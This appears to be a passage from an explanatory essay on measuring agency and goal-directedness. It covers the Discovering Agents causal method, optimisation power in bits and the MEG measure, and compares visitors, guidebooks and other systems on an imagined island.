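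An online encyclopaedia meets the exchange condition much better than a printed one. The researchers who edited Wikipedia changed its text from outside, most of the change lasted for months, and it altered where tourists stayed. Wikipedia was therefore influenced, retained that influence, and influenced others in turn. We can still decline to call it an agent, but only because the framework treats the exchange condition as necessary and not sufficient for agency.

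## A mouse on an icy floor: does behaviour change when its consequences change?

The guidebook that every reader obeys determines where people walk, but its text stays the same whatever happens to them. A visitor who learns that a path no longer leads to water will take another one. *Discovering Agents* uses this difference to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

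The paper contrasts a firm with a rock. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change its price if its customers became more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as a purpose-made plug, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. Just watching the rock block the pipe would not reveal this. Kenton and colleagues therefore object to the approach in *Agents and Devices*, which judges whether something is an agent by how well a goal compresses a description of its observed behaviour, and so could count the rock as an agent.

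### Four versions of the floor

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. The mouse knows these odds but can't see the cheese. Its chances of getting the cheese are

going right: (0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.70

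going left: (0.75 × 0.1) + (0.25 × 0.9) = 0.30

so it should go right. We can then change the ice, the cheese or both:

| Chance of reaching the chosen side (p) | Chance that the cheese is on the right (q) | Cheese if it goes right | Cheese if it goes left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
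| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

A clockwork mouse that always goes right would get the cheese as often as the real one in the first and last rows. The two differ only in the middle rows, where the real mouse switches to the left.

The example has three ordinary variables: the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. *Discovering Agents* adds a **mechanism variable** for each, which determines how that variable depends on the ones before it. The mechanism is p for the position, q for the cheese and the mouse's decision rule for the choice. Pushing the mouse to the right in a single trial changes its position but doesn't change any of the mechanisms. Laying a carpet over the ice for every trial does change a mechanism, and the mouse can learn about the change from earlier trials.

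The method for finding agents then has four steps.

1. Hold everything else fixed, change one variable and see which others respond. The mouse's rule responds to changes in both p and q, so we draw arrows from these two mechanisms to the rule.
2. Separate ends from means. We arrange for the mouse to get cheese or not regardless of where it stands, and the mouse stops adapting to the ice. Its position therefore matters only as a means. Nothing else in the model depends on the cheese, so there is nothing to cut off, and the rule still responds to q.
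3. Check that the response depends on the consequences of the choice. If we stop the choice from affecting the mouse's position, the rule should stop responding to q. A response that continued would have some other cause.
4. An arrow that passes both checks leads from something the agent values to a decision. Here it leads from the cheese to the mouse's choice.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this method gives the correct diagram under five assumptions. One is that agents always choose the best rule available to them. Another is that they never switch between equally good rules without a reason. This matters when p or q is exactly 0.5, because both directions then give the mouse an even chance.

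The method can separate deliberate influence from side effects. Suppose a system that recommends articles also changes its readers' opinions. This influence can be deliberate even if the designers train the system to maximise the clicks that a model of its readers predicts. If that model is built from past clicks, a change in how readers respond to articles will change the model, and then the recommendations. The system is adapting to its own effect on people, so the paper counts that effect as goal-directed.

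### Moving the water

On the island, we divert the water from valley five to valley two and put up notices everywhere. A visitor on the way to valley five reads one and turns towards valley two. Every printed copy of the guidebook still lists the water in valley five, but the editors also read a notice and change the location to valley two in the next edition.

The copies therefore have influence, but only the editors adapt. The paper treats the thermostat similarly, as an agent only together with the process that designed it. The hurricane also fails the test, because moving the houses in its way would not change its path. The relay that matched the visitor's plasticity fails too, since it repeats its input whatever its output leads to.

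Whether the method identifies the editors as agents depends on why they revise the book. If they want readers to find water, they will stop revising it when nobody reads it, and the method will label the text a decision aimed at readers finding water. If they care about accuracy for its own sake, they will revise it anyway, so the third step would fail and the method would miss them unless the model had a variable for whether the text is correct. Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on the choice of variables, noting for example that if a model leaves out a decision, the method will label that decision's immediate effects as decisions instead.

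Similarly, a program trained by trial and reward would have turned out differently if its actions had had different effects during training. But once it stops learning, it will carry on as before even if those effects change. *Discovering Agents* therefore counts the training process as an agent but not, in general, the finished program. When a person and a robot have exactly the same goal, the paper's method also assigns all their decisions to a single agent, which the paper treats as an error to fix.

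### A visitor who hasn't heard

Without the notices, the visitor would fail the test at first. If the water moved overnight and nobody told them, they would walk to valley five the next morning, as they would if they followed the guidebook.

Kenton and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring changes that the agent can respond to, either because someone announces them or because they last long enough for the agent to learn about them. The result then depends on how long we wait. *Agency from a causal perspective* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2023) suggests treating the speed of adaptation as a separate quantity, which we could measure by making changes on different timescales.

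Suppose the water moves to one of the other seven valleys at random, and the visitor carries enough to drink while searching one valley a day. They find valley five dry on the first day, so they have a 1/7 chance of finding the water on each of the next seven days.

| | If someone announces the change | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor | Goes to the right valley the same day | Changes course on day 2 and finds water on day 5 on average, day 8 at the latest |
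| Editors with a yearly edition | Correct the next edition | Correct the next edition after a reader complains |
| Printed copy | Never changes | Never changes |

A one-day test without notices can't distinguish the visitor from the book. A test that ran for thousands of years would count some slow processes as adaptation. *Agency from a causal perspective* gives the example of a species evolving warmer fur in response to cold weather, where a person would put on a coat. Anyone comparing two systems therefore has to choose a timescale, just as they had to choose a horizon for empowerment.

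Adapting well also takes information. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that a thermostat pursues its temperature only while the mechanisms around it stay the same, whereas an agent that kept succeeding after any rewiring would need a model of which mechanism does what. It reports a theorem by Richens and Everitt that makes this precise. We tell an agent about each change to its environment, and its **regret** is how far its policy falls short of the best one for the changed environment. If the regret is small for every local change, then in almost all environments that meet the theorem's conditions, the agent's choices determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects its goal. If the regret is zero, the model is exact.

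We can infer this model from a visitor's choices, much as we can from the paired bets on where a path leads. If a visitor prefers valley two to valley five whenever we tell them that valley two's chance of water is above 60%, they are treating valley five's chance as 60%. The theorem assumes that the agent knows which change we have made, so it doesn't cover a visitor who hasn't heard about a change.

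Richens and colleagues argue that it is better to infer an agent's model from its competence than to assume it has one, because we can measure competence. An encyclopaedia may well describe the causes of everything on the island, but it makes no choices from which we could infer a model.

### Hitting a small target

Adaptation shows whether a system is steering, but not how well. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a score for this in bits. It needs a ranking of outcomes from best to worst, and a **baseline**, which gives the probability of each outcome if nothing were optimising. The optimisation power of an outcome x is

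OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x, under the baseline)

Suppose a visitor ranks the eight valleys, and the baseline is equally likely to lead to any of them. Reaching the best valley scores −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits. The second best scores −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits, and the worst scores 0.

This corrects a fault in entropy reduction, which gave the highest possible score to the visitor who always walked one valley past the water. If only the valley with water counts as good, that visitor now scores 0 bits, because every possible outcome is at least as good as ending up in a dry valley.

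But someone who wanders at random reaches the water one time in eight and scores 3 bits when they do, so they average 0.38 bits despite doing nothing beyond the baseline. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* also objected that the score depends mainly on the size of the problem. If a signpost on the beach points to the water, following it scores 3 bits on an island with eight valleys and 10 bits on one with 1,024, for the same effort.

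The score also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) considers someone who gets the second best of three outcomes. If the three are equally likely at baseline, this result scores 0.58 bits, whether it is nearly as good as the best outcome or barely better than the worst. Using utilities instead of ranks should help, but utilities have no natural zero or unit, so a sensible score must not change when we shift or rescale them.

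One formula in the essay measures every utility from the worst outcome, then replaces the probability with the share of the baseline's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. This fails in the island example. If water is worth 1 and a dry valley is worth 0, all of the expected utility comes from the valley with water, so the share is 1 and reaching the water scores 0 bits. Adding an imaginary volcano worth −1,000, which nobody can ever reach, raises the score for the same walk to almost exactly 3 bits.

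The difficulty goes deeper than one bad formula. It seems reasonable to require that a score should

- not change when we rescale the utilities;
- not change when we shift them;
- vary smoothly with the probabilities and utilities;
- be zero when expected utility is the same as in the baseline;
- rise whenever expected utility rises;
- give a coin toss between two actions the average of their two scores.

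Together, these requirements imply that the score must be the gain in expected utility over the baseline, in some chosen unit. This is a reasonable measure, but it adds nothing to the theory of expected utility. The last requirement means that an action's score is an average of scores for individual outcomes. Since the score also rises with expected utility, the outcome scores must rank every gamble in the same order as the utilities do, and two functions that agree on every gamble can differ only in their zero and unit. For a visitor who always reaches water, the gain is 1 − 1/8 = 0.875, the same as the value of information for the visitor who had memorised the guidebook.

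We could drop the requirement about coin tosses and instead measure the smallest shift in the baseline probabilities that would do as well. A standard measure of the shift from probabilities p to p′ is Σ p log₂(p/p′). Reaching the water nine times in ten scores 2.4 bits and 99 times in 100 scores 5.3 bits, but certain success has an infinite score.

None of these versions specifies what the baseline should be. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one reader points out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and argues that finding the right default probabilities is the entire problem. On the island, walking to the water scores 3 bits if the baseline is random wandering. It scores 0 if the baseline is local people, who all know the way, and infinity if the baseline is staying on the beach, which never leads to water. To work out what would have happened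 without the agent, we also need to know which part of the world to remove, so it is easier to use the measure to score a suspected agent than to find one.

### Goals that predict behaviour

Yudkowsky also held that we should treat something as an optimiser only if doing so helps us predict it, much as Dennett suggested for agents.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turn this idea into a number in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. Two of them had worked on *Discovering Agents*, but they fault its method for giving only a yes-or-no answer and for not defining what makes a variable a mechanism. One can draw the same mouse with or without mechanism variables, and the method finds an agent only when they are included. MacDermott and colleagues also call the method theoretical rather than practical. Tom Everitt, who worked on both papers, had already commented on zac_kenton's announcement of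 *Discovering Agents* that its main value was to clarify concepts, and that practical algorithms were almost irrelevant.

Their measure is **maximum entropy goal-directedness**, or MEG. We pick a possible goal and predict how something pursuing it would behave, from hopeless to perfect. For each level of success, the prediction is the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that we assume nothing except the goal. In a single decision with N options, the predicted probability of an action in a given situation is proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β represents competence. MEG is the improvement over guessing at random:

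MEG = max over β of E[log₂ P_β(action | situation)] − log₂(1/N)

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or its right, and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction also gives an 80% probability to moving towards the cheese. MEG is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits, compared with 1 bit for a mouse that always gets the cheese. (The paper uses natural logarithms, which give 0.19 and 0.69.) A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 1 bit, because the cheese predicts its behaviour equally well. They mention that we could give such behaviour a negative score.

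MEG doesn't change when we shift or rescale the utilities. They also prove that it is zero for any goal that the system can't affect. If the goal is that someone reaches water, we can apply it to familiar cases:

| Case | MEG |
|---|---|
| Visitor who knows where the water is and always goes there | 3 bits |
| Visitor who goes to the right valley nine times in ten, otherwise a random wrong one | 2.25 bits |
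| Visitor who always walks one valley past the water | 0.19 bits |
| New visitor with one move | 0 bits |
| New visitor with two moves, who stays put only if the first valley is wet | 0.54 bits |
| Accurate guidebook that nobody reads | 0 bits |
| Guidebook that says "valley five" on every island and that readers obey | 0 bits |
| Accurate guidebook that readers obey | 3 bits |

Most of these scores seem right. The new visitor's score starts at 0, because no goal can guide a first move made in complete ignorance, and rises once they can react to what they see. But the accurate guidebook that readers obey gets the same score as the visitor who knows the way. On all eight islands, the text is exactly what it would be if it were trying to get readers to water. MEG doesn't show that the editors are responsible for this, or that a printed copy would stay the same if the water moved.

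MacDermott and colleagues recognise the cause of this problem: MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in the situations that actually occur. They suggest that changing the environment, as in *Discovering Agents*, might separate real goals from apparent ones, but leave this for future work. They also prove that if a system's actions affect next week only through tomorrow's state, the system must score at least as high for goals about tomorrow as for goals about next week. Evidence of a long-term goal will therefore show up early, but MEG alone can't tell us whether the system wants tomorrow's outcome for its own sake or as a means to next week's. Breaking the link between tomorrow and next week, as in the second step of the earlier method, could tell us which it is.

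The choice of possible goals matters just as much. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score if we allow goals about its own actions. A book with "valley five" printed in it perfectly fits the goal of displaying "valley five". MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would reveal little.

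One test of the measure used a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. The program starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without falling off a cliff along the top row, while wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. Its score for the intended goal was 2.4 when it moved at random 10% of the time, but fell to 0.2 at 50% and nearly 0 at 80%.

A second experiment made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four, and used the best policy for each version. It measured MEG for the intended goal, then used a neural network to search for the goal over the grid's squares that best predicted the behaviour.

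| Size of the goal | MEG for the intended goal | MEG for the best goal the search found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The first score mostly fell as the task got easier, because many policies do well on an easy task, so success is weaker evidence of trying. The second score stayed high because the program always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its behaviour better than the official one. The second score is the lower of the two in the first row because the search can miss the best goal.

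A simpler approach is to compare behaviour with the best possible policy. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) counts how many of a model's moves in grid worlds are optimal. Accuracy fell as the grids got larger and had more obstacles. But a model may be just as goal-directed on a large grid and only worse at finding the way, and this kind of score can't distinguish a weaker goal from weaker navigation. MEG allows for incompetence by fitting β, although it still falls as mistakes become more common.

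### Ten dimensions and no single ranking

Adaptation and goal-directedness measure different things, since the obeyed guidebook scores 0 on one and 3 bits on the other. *Agency from a causal perspective* treats such quantities separately. It lists eight dimensions of agency, four of which concern adaptation, and then adds two more.

| Dimension | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Degrees of freedom | How many options the system has |
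| Influence | How much its behaviour affects the world |
| Speed of adaptation | How soon it responds to a change |
| Effectiveness of adaptation | How well it does after a change compared with before |
| Robustness | Which changes in its environment it can cope with |
| Retargetability | Which changes of goal it can cope with |
| Coherence | How far its decisions serve the same goal |
| Self-preservation | How far it acts to keep itself in existence |
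| Separation | How distinct it is from its environment, for example because of a skin or cell wall |
| Information | How much it perceives or knows about its environment |

The essay ranks a human above a fish and a fish above a thermostat. It gives no clear order for people and AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, because AlphaGo pursues its goal more coherently but has far fewer options.

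These scores also depend on which variables the model includes. In the essay's example, Mr Jones waters his lawn with a sprinkler. If the sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, but he may have plenty in a model that includes walking around the garden. The same reasoning applies to the prisoner, who can't choose a valley but can still choose what to say to the guard.

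A list like this gives a definite order only when one system scores at least as high as another on every dimension. The obeyed guidebook ranks above the closed one because it has more influence and is otherwise the same. But it can't be ranked against the visitor. On arrival, the visitor has 0 bits of information about the water and 3 bits of influence over where they go, and is certain to find the water within eight days of any move. The guidebook has 3 bits of information, 3 bits of influence over its reader, and no chance of adapting. If each bit of information is worth w points, and each bit of influence and certain adaptation are worth one point each, the visitor scores 4 and the guidebook scores 3w + 3. The guidebook scores higher whenever w is more than 1/3, but information theory doesn't determine the value of w.

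One of the original reasons for measuring agency was to find the most agent-like part of an unlabelled physical record, and that search also needs a single score to maximise. With ten dimensions, it would return every candidate that no other candidate beat on all ten. These could include a library for its information, a hurricane for its influence and a person for their adaptation.

MacDermott and colleagues leave open whether all these dimensions reduce to a few independent ones. They also suggest that influence, adaptation and coherence might each set an upper limit on how goal-directed a system can be. If so, it would make more sense to multiply the scores than to add them, because a system that scored zero on any of the three would score zero overall. Multiplying also avoids having to choose w, since a change of units multiplies every score by the same factor and doesn't change their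 order. With influence and adaptation alone, the obeyed guidebook gets 3 × 0 = 0 and the visitor gets 3 × 1 = 3. Stored information would have to be left out of the product, because the newly arrived visitor has none and would also score zero.
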